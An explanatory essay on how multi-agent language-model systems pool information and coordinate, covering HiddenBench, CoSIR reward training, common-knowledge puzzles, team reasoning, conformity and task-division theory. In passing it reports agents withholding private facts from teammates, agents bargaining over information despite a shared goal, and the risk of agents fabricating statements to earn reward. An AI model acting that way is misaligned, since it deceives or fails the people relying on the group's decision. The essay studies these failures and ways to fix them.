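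Li, Naito and Shirado turned the method into HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks (*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, 2025). In one task, four agents choose between three shelters. The facts all four share make West City and East Town look good, and include a mudslide on the trails to North Hill, which is the right answer. One agent knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck.

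None of these facts looks decisive alone. For example, a high river matters much more once someone mentions the dam. A shared goal makes it rational to report facts that are likely to change a decision, but here an agent can't tell which facts those are without knowing what its teammates know.

Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Groups running on Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, at 67.1%. Li and colleagues also ran three of the tasks with human groups, whose accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it. People who had all the facts scored 60.4%.

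Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a hidden-profile experiment with newer models. In 400 episodes per model, groups of four agents discussed two options in scenarios such as hiring, investment and buying property, then voted. A single agent with all the facts chose the right option nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 gave it a majority about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. The facts that all the agents shared had misled these groups, and discussion did not correct the error.

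Anthropic concludes that performance on this task rises with a model's intelligence, but Li and colleagues found that neither size nor individual reasoning ability reliably predicted how well groups did. Li and colleagues tested models from four families, while much of the improvement in Anthropic's experiment comes from one model, Mythos 5. Its results show that language-model agents can pool scattered facts fairly well without special rules, but they don't show that every stronger model will do so.

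### Stating facts and giving them weight

A group can fail a hidden-profile task because its members never mention the decisive facts or because the others pay too little attention to them. To test which was happening, Li and colleagues attached everything an agent knew to its first message in 18 tasks. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The models could combine the facts once they had them, so the groups had failed mainly because agents did not share what they knew.

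Telling agents to share information helped less than giving them a procedure that required it. On three tasks, an instruction to share all information raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from about 23% to 47%. On the 18 tasks, a short discussion procedure raised it from 3.7% to 80.0%, without telling agents that their information differed. For two rounds, each agent stated one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. The agents' goal was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the rules of the discussion.

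Models can also give facts the wrong weight after agents have shared them. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, gave a model the facts from a discussion, with tags showing which agents held each one, and asked it to decide. The model gave extra weight to facts that many agents held, even though those facts were widely held only because the experimenters had given them to everyone. When private facts supported the right answer, removing the tags raised accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points across four models, including two from DeepSeek's V4 series. In unscripted discussions, a model that read the full transcript decided less accurately than one that read nothing.

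Imel and colleagues also identify a weakness in HiddenBench. Its private facts are nearly always the useful ones. One model chose correctly 91% of the time when it saw only the private facts, and 6% of the time when it saw only the shared ones. An agent could therefore score well by pushing whatever it alone knows. In a new set of tasks, where private facts were as likely to mislead as to help, keeping the rarest facts worked no better on average than keeping facts at random. A high score on HiddenBench is good evidence that agents disclose what they know, but weaker evidence that they can tell which facts matter.

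Discussion also uses computation that the agents could have spent working separately. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by comparing a group with as many independent agents as could run on the same number of tokens (the units of text that a model produces). The strictest comparison counts the independent agents as successful if any one of them is right. When facts were split among the agents and they forwarded their private ones, groups running on Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open model, still did better than the independent agents by about a third. No method of choosing among separate answers could have done as well, so the gain must have come from combining facts.

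### Rewarding useful messages

Developers can also train models to share information. The obvious method is to reward every agent when the group gets the right answer, but this gives little guidance about which messages helped. An agent that reveals the decisive fact gets the same reward as one that repeats what everyone already knows.

In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose CoSIR, a method that rewards each message for the information it gives the listeners. Training uses a simple game in which two to four agents choose among four options. A table rates each option as −1, 0 or +1 on five attributes, and the option with the highest total is correct. Each agent sees only part of the table. The agents talk in ordinary language, and a separate program extracts the ratings they report or request.

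Let Kᵢ be everything that agent i has seen or heard, and y* the correct option. The training software considers every complete table that is consistent with Kᵢ and has a single best option. P(y* | Kᵢ) is the share of those tables in which y* wins. Team surprisal is

Φ(K) = −Σᵢ log₂ P(y* | Kᵢ).

An agent that gives the correct option a probability of 1/4 adds 2 bits to this sum, one that gives it 1/2 adds 1 bit, and one that is certain of it adds nothing. A message's value is how much it lowers the sum.

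Suppose that only Agent 1 knows that option A has a safety rating of +1. Agents 2 and 3 each give the correct option a probability of 1/4, so together they contribute 4 bits. When Agent 1 tells them about the rating, both probabilities rise to 1/2 and their contribution falls to 2 bits. Agent 1's own knowledge doesn't change, so the message is worth 2 bits. Repeating it is worth nothing because nobody's probability changes.

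The actual reward is smaller, at 0.7 × 2 − 0.01 = 1.39. The software multiplies the value by 0.7 because each listener misses an ordinary message 30% of the time during training, and it subtracts 0.01 for reading a statement.

If agents were rewarded only for lowering surprisal, an agent could earn a reward by inventing a rating that happens to point to the right option. A statement therefore earns a positive reward only if it is true and the speaker has evidence for it, and the software penalises fabrication. True statements can also mislead temporarily, as when the best option has one poor rating and the others are still unknown. The software does not penalise an agent for reporting such a rating, apart from the small deduction for reading.

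Agents earn a reward for each request based on how much a truthful answer would lower the team's surprisal. They also earn rewards for private answers that make good use of what teammates told them, since sharing information helps only if the recipients use it.

Chen and colleagues trained three small open models this way and tested them on seven tasks not seen in training. These included a counting task with the data divided among agents, questions whose answers require facts from two documents held by different agents, and HiddenBench. For comparison, they trained the same models in the same game with a reward for the team's final result alone. The table shows the average score across the seven tasks.

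| Model | Before training | Trained on outcomes alone | Trained with CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

CoSIR raised the score of every model on every task. It beat training on outcomes alone in 19 of the 21 comparisons, tied in one and lost in one (HiddenBench with the Gemma model). Some of the gains are smaller than the variation between runs, but Qwen3-8B's improvement on HiddenBench is fairly clear. Its score rose from 64% to 75%, compared with 67% after training on outcomes alone. These scores are not comparable with the 30.1% average that Li and colleagues report, partly because Chen and colleagues let the Qwen models reason at length before their final votes.

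In one HiddenBench case, four agents had to choose a warehouse for relief supplies after a storm. The facts given to all four favoured Central Depot, but the right choice was Hilltop Storage. Before training, two agents never mentioned that Central Depot had lost its backup generator or that only Hilltop had a full staff, and the group unanimously chose a third warehouse, which had lost half its roof. After training, the agents raised both facts in the first round and all four chose Hilltop.

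In the counting task, agents had to count how often a word appeared in lists divided among them. Before training, they exchanged totals without showing their lists and agreed on 18, when the correct answer was 5. After training, one agent still miscounted, but it also showed its list, and a teammate corrected the error. Sharing evidence as well as conclusions can therefore help agents catch honest mistakes.

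The broader measurements are less striking. The proportion of private facts that agents disclosed on HiddenBench rose from 68.5% to 74.3% for Qwen3-8B, from 24.5% to 33.9% for Qwen3-4B and from 9.9% to 15.3% for the Gemma model. This measure is rough because it relies on matching words and can miss paraphrases. Before training, the two Qwen models were almost equally accurate despite the large gap in measured disclosure. Another language model judged whole conversations from three of the tasks and found that agents withheld information in 18.5% of them before training and 18.7% after. Agents ignored their teammates less often, in 26.3% of conversations before training and 22.8% after. Some of CoSIR's benefit may therefore come from agents paying more attention to what their teammates say.

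All three models are small, and the training game has one answer for the whole team and no individual revenues. The training teaches agents how to share, but no direct evidence yet shows that it would stop a model like o3 from bargaining. The reward also depends on a complete table with a known best option, which most real projects lack.

He and colleagues train a model without needing a known answer. They use its own group's messages, keeping mainly opening messages that cover all of the sender's private facts. After two rounds of this, groups running on a 9-billion-parameter model beat a strict standard, which counts independent agents as successful if any one of them is right. Checking that a message is complete is much easier than measuring its value, but it rewards an agent for sending everything, which takes a lot of communication when agents know a great deal.

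## Must the agents know that the goal is shared?

Yadav and colleagues told each of their ten agents to maximise the group's revenue, but did not tell any agent that the other nine had the same instruction. Not knowing that the others share the goal can be enough to keep an agent from acting on it.

Suppose a group gains 10 if agents A and B both work on a job, loses 5 if only one of them does, and gets nothing if neither does. Both agents care only about the group's total, but A thinks there is a 20% chance that B does, and expects an agent with a private goal to stay away. The expected value to A of working on the job is then 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2, so A stays away. B has the same doubt about A and also stays away, so the group misses out on 10.

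Telling A the truth about B doesn't help by itself, because B still doubts A and will stay away, and A can work this out. If B then learns the truth about A in private, A doesn't know that B has learned it. Each private message settles one doubt but leaves another. Common knowledge would remove all these doubts, but two classic problems show how hard it is to create common knowledge by exchanging messages.

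### Two generals and a messenger

According to *Common knowledge revisited*, Gray introduced the coordinated attack problem in 1978. Two generals are camped on opposite hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose, so neither will attack unless he is certain the other will too. They have not agreed on a plan in advance and can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

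General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows, so A won't attack. B sends a confirmation. If it arrives, A knows that B knows, but B can't be sure of that and won't attack either. A could confirm the confirmation, but then A wouldn't know whether that message had arrived.

No cleverer procedure avoids this:

1. Suppose that some procedure does lead both generals to attack and never lets one attack alone. Let n be the smallest number of delivered messages after which they attack. It can't be 0, because they have no plan to attack without communicating.
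2. The general who sent the last of these messages can't tell whether it arrived, and so attacks either way.
3. The other general must then attack even if the message doesn't arrive, since nobody may attack alone.
4. So n − 1 delivered messages are enough, which contradicts the choice of n.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, explain the result in terms of knowledge. They prove that under any correct procedure, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. They also prove that if no message is guaranteed to arrive, communication can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't be otherwise.

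However, the generals' standard is extreme. If A sends three messengers and each has a 10% chance of capture, at least one gets through 99.9% of the time. Most commanders and designers of AI systems would accept that risk. The impossibility would matter much less in practice if agents could act almost as if they had common knowledge after exchanging many confirmations.

### The electronic mail game

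*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) shows that they sometimes can't. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, *Rubinstein's Proof*, the players Lizzi and Joanna each choose A or B. The situation is ordinary with probability 0.51 and special with probability 0.49, and only Lizzi sees which it is. The payoffs below are one example for which the argument works.

| | Both choose A | Both choose B | They choose differently |
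|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary situation** | 2 each | 0 each | −4 for the one who chose B, 0 for the other |
| **Special situation** | 0 each | 2 each | −4 for the one who chose B, 0 for the other |

If the situation is special, Lizzi's computer automatically sends Joanna a message. Joanna's computer confirms it, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Say each message has a 10% chance of getting lost. Each player sees only how many messages her own computer has sent.

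1. If Lizzi's computer has sent nothing, she knows that the situation is ordinary. B can never pay her more than A there, so she chooses A.
2. If Joanna's computer has sent nothing, either the situation is ordinary (probability 0.51) or Lizzi's first message got lost (0.49 × 0.1 = 0.049). It is therefore 91% likely that the situation is ordinary and Lizzi is choosing A. Joanna chooses A too.
3. If Lizzi's computer has sent one message, she knows that the situation is special. Either her message got lost (0.1), or it arrived and Joanna's confirmation got lost (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The first is 53% likely, and Joanna then chooses A, by step 2. Choosing B would pay Lizzi at most 0.53 × (−4) + 0.47 × 2 ≈ −1.2, while A pays 0. She chooses A.
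4. If Joanna's computer has sent one message, she knows that the situation is special and that Lizzi knows it. But her confirmation may have got lost, again with a probability of 53%, and Lizzi then chooses A, by step 3. So Joanna chooses A, and the same reasoning applies to every higher count.

So even after a thousand confirmations, both players choose A, though both know that B would be better. A more reliable channel doesn't help, because a player whose last message has gone unanswered always thinks it slightly more likely that her message got lost than that the reply did. A reply could get lost only if her message had arrived.

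### How much belief is enough

Lizzi doesn't need to be certain that Joanna will choose B. If q is the probability that she will, then in the special situation Lizzi's average payoff from B is 2q − 4(1 − q), which is positive when q is above 2/3. In *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, Monderer and Samet (1989) replace common knowledge with common p-belief, which allows for such thresholds. A fact is common p-belief when each player believes it with probability at least p, each believes with probability at least p that all of them do so, and so on without end. When p is high enough given the payoffs, agents can often coordinate much as they would with common knowledge.

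Instead of checking endless levels of belief, it is enough to find an event whose occurrence makes everyone believe, with probability at least p, that it has happened, and also believe the fact in question with probability at least p. In the electronic mail game, no event meets both conditions at the required 2/3, because however long the exchange lasts, the player waiting for a reply thinks there is only a 47% chance that her last message arrived.

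The automatic confirmations cause the trouble, and Lizzi and Joanna coordinate better with one message than with a thousand. If Lizzi's computer sends one message and Joanna's never replies, Lizzi is 90% sure that the message arrived, and Joanna is certain of the situation if she receives it. Whenever the message arrives, both therefore believe with probability at least 0.9 that it has. If Joanna chooses B on receiving it, choosing B gives Lizzi an average payoff of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.4, so both can choose B.

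Rubinstein's result also depends on each agent counting only her own payoff. When Lizzi chooses A to be safe, she protects herself but risks leaving Joanna with −4. Suppose instead that they share a goal, so that each one's payoff is the sum of the two, and that confirmations are again endless. Their rule is "choose B once you know that the situation is special". If Lizzi has sent one message and received no reply, she can expect about 0.53 × (−4) + 0.47 × 4 ≈ −0.2 from B and 0.47 × (−4) ≈ −1.9 from A, so she follows the rule. Joanna does too, and their total averages 3.6. It would be 4 if messages never got lost, and 2.0 if both always chose A.

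Agents with a shared goal can therefore manage without common knowledge of the situation, but they still need to expect each other to follow the rule. Always choosing A remains an equilibrium under the shared goal, because a player who expects her partner to choose A would only do harm by choosing B.

### What a public instruction adds

An announcement that everyone hears, and that everyone can see the others hearing, avoids the chain of confirmations. *Common knowledge revisited* illustrates this with the muddy children puzzle. In its simplest form, two children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether either knows if they are muddy themselves. At first neither can answer. Each then reasons that if their own forehead were clean, the other would have answered at once, so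 both now know that they are muddy. Both could already see that someone was muddy, but neither knew that the other knew until the announcement made it common knowledge.

A developer can do the same for a group of AI agents by giving them all one instruction that lists its recipients, such as "All ten agents in this group have received this text, and all ten have the goal described below." If each agent instead received an identical private prompt without that sentence, the agents would have the same goal but would not know that they share it.

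The instruction doesn't have to reach every agent with certainty. Suppose each of the ten has an independent 99% chance of receiving and retaining it. An agent that has it can be 0.99⁹ ≈ 91% sure that the other nine do too, well above the 2/3 that Lizzi needed. At 95% reliability the figure falls to 63%, too low if the task has Lizzi's payoffs and fails unless all ten take part. The figure also falls as the group grows, so tasks for larger groups have to tolerate some missing members.

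Passing the instruction along in smaller meetings is a poor substitute for telling all the agents together. *Faulty Communication* shows that the coordination failure in the electronic mail game also occurs with more than two players when they meet publicly but never all at once.

A public instruction makes its wording common knowledge, or nearly so, but it does not guarantee that each agent has adopted the goal. The agents that bargained over free information in Yadav and colleagues' game, for example, may not have adopted their shared goal. An agent that suspects its teammates have not adopted the goal has the same doubts that A and B had about each other.

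### High or Low?

Common knowledge of a shared goal may not settle what the agents should do. In the Hi-Lo game, two players choose High or Low at the same time. They each get 10 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and 0 if they choose differently. Their interests are identical, and all of this is common knowledge.

Standard game theory does not rule out Low, even though High seems the obvious choice. Both choosing Low is an equilibrium, because a player who expects Low from the other gets 1 by matching and 0 by switching. High is better for a player who thinks the other will choose it with probability above 1/11. But a rational player has a reason to expect High only if the other player expects High from them, and the other's expectation depends in turn on theirs. Because this reasoning is circular, knowing that both are rational doesn't give either player a reason to expect High.

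The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed changing the question each player asks from "what should I do, given what the other will do?" to "what should we do?" Answering the first question requires a forecast of the other player's choice. A player who asks the second, which is called team reasoning, finds the combination of choices that is best for the group and does their own part in it. In Hi-Lo, that combination is for both to choose High, and finding it requires no forecast.

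Critics object that team reasoning assumes the group identification it needs to explain. Only a player who already identifies with the group has a reason to ask what "we" should do, and the payoffs alone don't create that identification. Two players can have identical payoffs and still each reason as an individual, as standard theory assumes. Bacharach held that identification depends on how people come to see their situation, and that some situations encourage it more than others. Sugden added that members need some assurance that the others are also reasoning as a team. Players therefore still need some knowledge about each other, although in Hi-Lo they need very little. Even if a partner who doesn't reason as a team always chooses Low, High is the better choice as long as the chance of a team-reasoning partner is above 1/11.

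Players can also choose High without any sense of "we". A player who thinks the other will choose at random expects 5 on average from High and 0.5 from Low. Two copies of one model that know they will follow the same rule can compare the possible rules and pick the best. If each chooses High with probability r, their average payoff is 10r² + (1 − r)², which is highest at r = 1. But training might not find that rule. The average payoff falls until r = 1/11 and rises after it, so training that makes small improvements from a starting point below 1/11 would lead both copies to Low.

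Developers can write "choose High" into the instruction for a choice they foresee. Team reasoning matters for the many choices that nobody foresaw, but it gives an answer only when one combination of actions is best. In the earlier example with two tasks, worth 10 and 6, it is equally good for A or B to take the bigger one, so asking what "we" should do doesn't tell the agents who should take it.

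### Thinking about the other agents

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested groups of ten agents on a number-guessing game. Each agent guesses a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know the size of the group and learn after each round only whether the total was too high or too low. In Riedl's example, the target is 55. If everyone guesses 5, the total is 50, and if everyone guesses 6, it is 60, so agents that all reason the same way alternate between totals that are too low and too high. To reach 55, some agents have to guess higher than others, and many combinations would work.

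Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, 200 with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended halving the remaining range after each round. The second added a persona for each agent, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and also asked agents to think about what the others might guess and adapt to complement the group.

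With the third prompt, agents settled into more distinct roles, some consistently guessing above their share and others below it. The current guesses of any three agents also helped to predict the group's next error, a sign of stable group behaviour that was missing with the other two prompts. But the groups did not hit the target significantly more often. Riedl found some evidence that thinking about the others helped indirectly, though the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

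Results with four other models, in 100 groups per prompt, point the same way. The table shows how often groups reached the target.

| Model | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |

Personas raised every model's success rate, but the request to think about others lowered it again for three of the four. Some of Qwen3's agents reasoned in circles about what the others might do and never reached a guess, until Riedl added a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept re-evaluating it. An agent that models the others can get stuck in the same regress as the players in Hi-Lo. The third prompt may also have had a weak effect because it described thinking about others as secondary to halving the range, a method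 that pushes all the agents toward the same guess.

All three prompts included an instruction to help the group reach the number, so the experiment varied how much agents thought about each other but not the stated goal. The results suggest that knowing about a common goal is not enough for agents to divide up the guesses. They can't show whether that knowledge is necessary, because no version of the experiment had agents who didn't know that the others were trying to reach the same target.

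### Agreement without a goal

Sometimes a group only needs to settle on the same option, and language-model agents can do this without a common goal. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless opinions, labelled k and z, with half the agents starting with each. The software then picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of everyone else's current opinions and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, no reward and no instruction to agree.

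In groups of 50, after an average of ten turns per agent, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached unanimity in all 20 runs. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For nearly every model, the probability of choosing k followed one formula:

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

Here m is the share of agents supporting k minus the share supporting z. The "majority force", β, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. If 30 of 50 agents support k, then m = 0.2. An agent with β = 1 then chooses k about 60% of the time, and one with β = 3.75 about 82% of the time. Small majorities grow much faster when β = 3.75.

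Groups reach unanimity within a reasonable time only if β exceeds roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In most models β also weakens as the group grows, which limits unanimity to groups of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest group tested. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be able to reach unanimity in larger groups.

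Agents therefore don't need mutual knowledge of a goal when any agreement will do and they can see the others' choices on a public list. But if most members of a group start with Low, following the majority gives the group no reason to prefer High. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up study in which models judged which of two lines matched a third. Models that were always right on their own began to give wrong answers when told that a group had given those answers. De Marzo calls majority-following an ingredient of coordination and notes that it has no bearing on how agents divide up work.

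### Using the work of an unknown partner

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, went further and left agents unaware that other agents existed. Four agents each received a short arithmetic task and access to a store for intermediate results. The prompt presented the store as part of the agent's own workspace, but all four agents shared it. Two of the tasks were halves of one problem. In one run, one agent had to add up the digits of 659838 to get C_A, its partner had to add up the digits of 861298 to get C_B, and both had to report C_A times C_B, although neither had the other's number.

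GPT-6 Astra's agents typically saved their own half under the name in the task, checked the store again, found the missing half and submitted the right answer, 39 × 34 = 1,326. The table shows this model's results in a follow-up with 50 runs per condition. The first figure in each cell comes from the original software, and the second from a version another researcher built independently.

| Condition | An agent read another's result | Both partners answered correctly |
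|---|---|---|
| **Shared store, told to check the workspace again** | 50 / 50 | 49 / 47 |
| **Shared store, not told to check again** | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| **Private stores, told to check again** | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The agents coordinated in the sense that one used what the other had produced, but they do not seem to have meant to. They treated C_A as a missing value that might be in the store. They saved their results just as often when the stores were private. Abrahamsson and colleagues also searched the reasoning of 381 agents that had read another agent's entry, and found an explicit reference to some other party in only 21 cases, none of them from GPT-6 Astra.

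The agents did not need mutual knowledge here because the experimenters had arranged everything it would normally provide. The task text gave both partners the same names for the two halves, and a stock phrase about checking the workspace made them look again after their partner had written to it. Without that phrase, GPT-6 Astra's agents looked once, while the workspace was still empty, and almost never found their partner's result.

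Other models failed at an earlier stage. In the original software, the agents holding the two halves saved an intermediate result in only 9 of 50 runs with Claude Sonnet 5 and in none of 100 with Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the experimenters put both halves in the store beforehand, these models found and used them almost every time. An agent that doesn't know it has a partner has little reason to save work for one. Telling the agents about each other would give them a reason to save their results, and to wait and check the store again, but none of the experiment's conditions did so.

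## How can agents with one goal divide the work efficiently?

As the example with two tasks showed, a shared goal doesn't settle which agent should do what, and the problem grows with the number of agents. Suppose ten agents face ten equally valuable tasks. As before, each agent has time for only one task, and duplicated work adds nothing. There are 3,628,800 equally good ways to give each agent a different task, and the agents have to settle on the same one.

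If ten agents each pick one of ten tasks at random, the probability that nobody picks a given task is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so the group covers about 65% of the tasks on average. If all ten reason alike and pick the first task on the list, they cover 10%. If their instructions assign each agent a number and the task with that number, they cover all the tasks.

### Agents that choose alike

Copies of one language model often make similar choices, even with a huge range of options. Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on a project to build a game, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop with no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to work together and each build something impressive, more than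 half chose one of two kinds of program. Those agents could talk to each other, so communication alone does not guarantee variety.

A duplicate branch name is only a nuisance, but similar behaviour can cause bigger problems when agents compete for a limited resource. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, 2.4 million requests led to 117 accepted jobs. Each agent was trying to get its own jobs through, so private goals may partly explain the number of requests.

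Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on protocols, but expects the forum's success to depend on the agents' prompts, their motivations and how readily the model collaborates. It also expects agents outside the lab to vary more, because they will have different contexts and run on different models.

### Matching is easier than splitting up

Choosing alike helps when agents need to match. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of each of 13 models play single-round games together without communicating, and told each copy that the others were the same model. They scored results from −1 (the worst joint outcome) through 0 (an equilibrium) to 1 (the best). Several open models scored above 0 when the players gained by matching, but below −0.5 when they gained by choosing differently. Two stronger models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat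 the equilibrium in nearly every type of two-player game. The study did not test these two in larger teams, where most of the open models did poorly.

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests both skills in one environment. Two copies of a model have ten steps to take eight targets and can't exchange messages. Some targets count only if exactly one agent selects them, and others only if both agents select them in the same step.

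If two agents choose independently among K targets by the same rule, the probability that they choose different targets is at most 1 − 1/K. Dividing eight targets between them takes at least four steps, which start with 8, 6, 4 and 2 targets left. The probability that they finish in four steps without a collision is therefore at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 27%, whichever model and prompt they share.

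With randomness switched off, the copies never managed to divide all the targets, even when one was called "Leader" and the other "Follower", because the labels don't assign particular targets to either agent. The table shows success rates for three prompts, all with the labels and some randomness.

| What the prompt asks each agent to do | Targets to divide | Targets to take together | Both kinds |
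|---|---|---|---|
| **Take the most useful action** | 41% | 97% | 57% |
| **Predict the other agent and respond** | 73% | 87% | 54% |
| **Work out the division from the targets and roles** | 99% | 100% | 99% |

Agents get limited use from predicting copies of themselves. Their predictions were more than 90% accurate when they had to meet at a target, but only about 30% accurate when they had to split up.

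With the third prompt, each agent first considers whether its role already determines its part, and whether each target needs one agent, both agents or several stages in turn. It then divides the targets in a standard order and takes the share that goes with its role. Both copies tend to arrive at the same division, and the labels now tell them apart. Part of this success comes from a convention in the prompt. However, when Yuan and colleagues gave the same instructions to agents that still had to predict each other, those agents succeeded only 79% of the time with both kinds of target.

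Identical agents without such labels may do better not to attempt the best division. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, ten robots earn 1 if they all choose action a, slightly more if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and nothing otherwise. If each robot chooses b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, exactly one chooses b only 39% of the time, so the robots earn more on average if they all choose a.

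### Improving the total one agent at a time

Agents that can see the current division can improve it step by step. Game theorists describe this process with potential games, which the economists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley analysed in 1996. A game is a potential game if there is a function Φ of everyone's actions such that, whenever one agent i changes its action from aᵢ to a′ᵢ and the others stay put,

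uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = Φ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

One function, Φ, therefore tracks every agent's incentive to change. When agents share a goal, Φ is the joint value V. Suppose agents take turns, and each changes its action only if doing so raises its payoff.

1. Every change raises Φ.
2. The group can therefore never return to an earlier combination of actions.
3. If the number of combinations is finite, the changes must eventually stop.
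4. They stop only when no agent can gain by changing alone, which is an equilibrium.

Agents can avoid some conflicts by taking turns. Suppose three agents in a ring each choose red or blue and want to differ from their neighbours. All start with red, and each switches if the other colour would match fewer of its neighbours' current colours. If they move at the same time, all three turn blue, then red, and so on forever. If they move one at a time, the first switches to blue and the others stay red, leaving one clash, which is unavoidable with three agents and two colours. *LoopBench* (2025) uses rings of this kind to test language-model agents, and shows each agent the history of its own and its neighbours' choices so that it can notice the oscillation.

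The stopping point may still be poor. Suppose agent 1 can do task X or task Y, each worth 1, while agent 2 can do only X or nothing.

| | Agent 2 does X | Agent 2 idles |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 does X** | 1 | 1 |
| **Agent 1 does Y** | 2 | 1 |

If agent 1 does X and agent 2 idles, the total is 1. Neither agent can raise it alone, because if agent 1 switches to Y, nobody does X, and if agent 2 does X, it only duplicates agent 1's work. The group is therefore in an equilibrium with an efficiency of 50%, although both agents want the total to be 2.

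Agents willing to make changes that leave the total the same could get out of this arrangement. Agent 1 could switch to Y, and agent 2 would then have a reason to do X. But if Y is worth only 0.99 and duplicating X wastes computation worth 0.01, the total falls whichever agent moves first. Agent 2 could solve the problem at once by telling agent 1 that it can do only X, and agent 1 would have reason to believe it because they share a goal. In a large group, though, the agents may not know which of their many possible messages matters, and the best division can be too hard to compute.

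### At least half of the best total

Under certain conditions, a group can't get stuck at anything worse than half of the best total. Adrian Vetta proved this in 2002. Liu, Chong and Pezeshki (2016), in *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups*, state the conditions. If V(a₋ᵢ) is the joint value without agent i's work, they are:

- **Diminishing returns (submodularity).** A piece of work adds no more when the group is already doing more.
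- **No harmful work.** Extra work never lowers V.
- **Enough reward.** Each agent's payoff is at least V(a) − V(a₋ᵢ), its marginal contribution.
- **No excess reward.** The payoffs add up to no more than V.

The proof compares an equilibrium a with the best plan a*.

1. Imagine adding everything in the best plan to the work already under way. Extra work never hurts, so the result is worth at least V(a*).
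2. By diminishing returns, this addition raises the total by no more than Σᵢ [V(a*ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − V(a₋ᵢ)], where each term is what agent i would contribute if it alone switched to its part in the best plan.
3. Each term is at most the payoff agent i would get from switching. Since a is an equilibrium, that is at most its current payoff.
4. The current payoffs add up to at most V(a), so V(a*) ≤ V(a) + V(a) = 2V(a).

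When n agents fully share a goal, each one's payoff is V, so the payoffs add up to nV and break the last condition, but the guarantee still holds. Agent i can't affect V(a₋ᵢ), so any change in its action alters V and its marginal contribution by the same amount. The equilibria are therefore the same whether every agent pursues V or each pursues its own marginal contribution. With diminishing returns, those contributions add up to no more than V, so they meet the condition.

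*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) proves more generally that the guarantee stays at one half however much weight each agent gives to the joint value rather than its own payoff, even if the weights differ between agents. It uses the example with tasks X and Y to prove that no higher guarantee is possible.

The guarantee is better when agents' tasks overlap less. Suppose other work can reduce the value of any agent's work by at most a fraction c of what it would be worth alone. An equilibrium then achieves at least 1/(1 + c) of the best total, which is 83% for c = 0.2 and 100% when the tasks don't overlap. Liu and colleagues also show that the guarantee can improve if agents form groups whose members choose their actions together. If agents 1 and 2 did this in the example, they would reach a total of 2.

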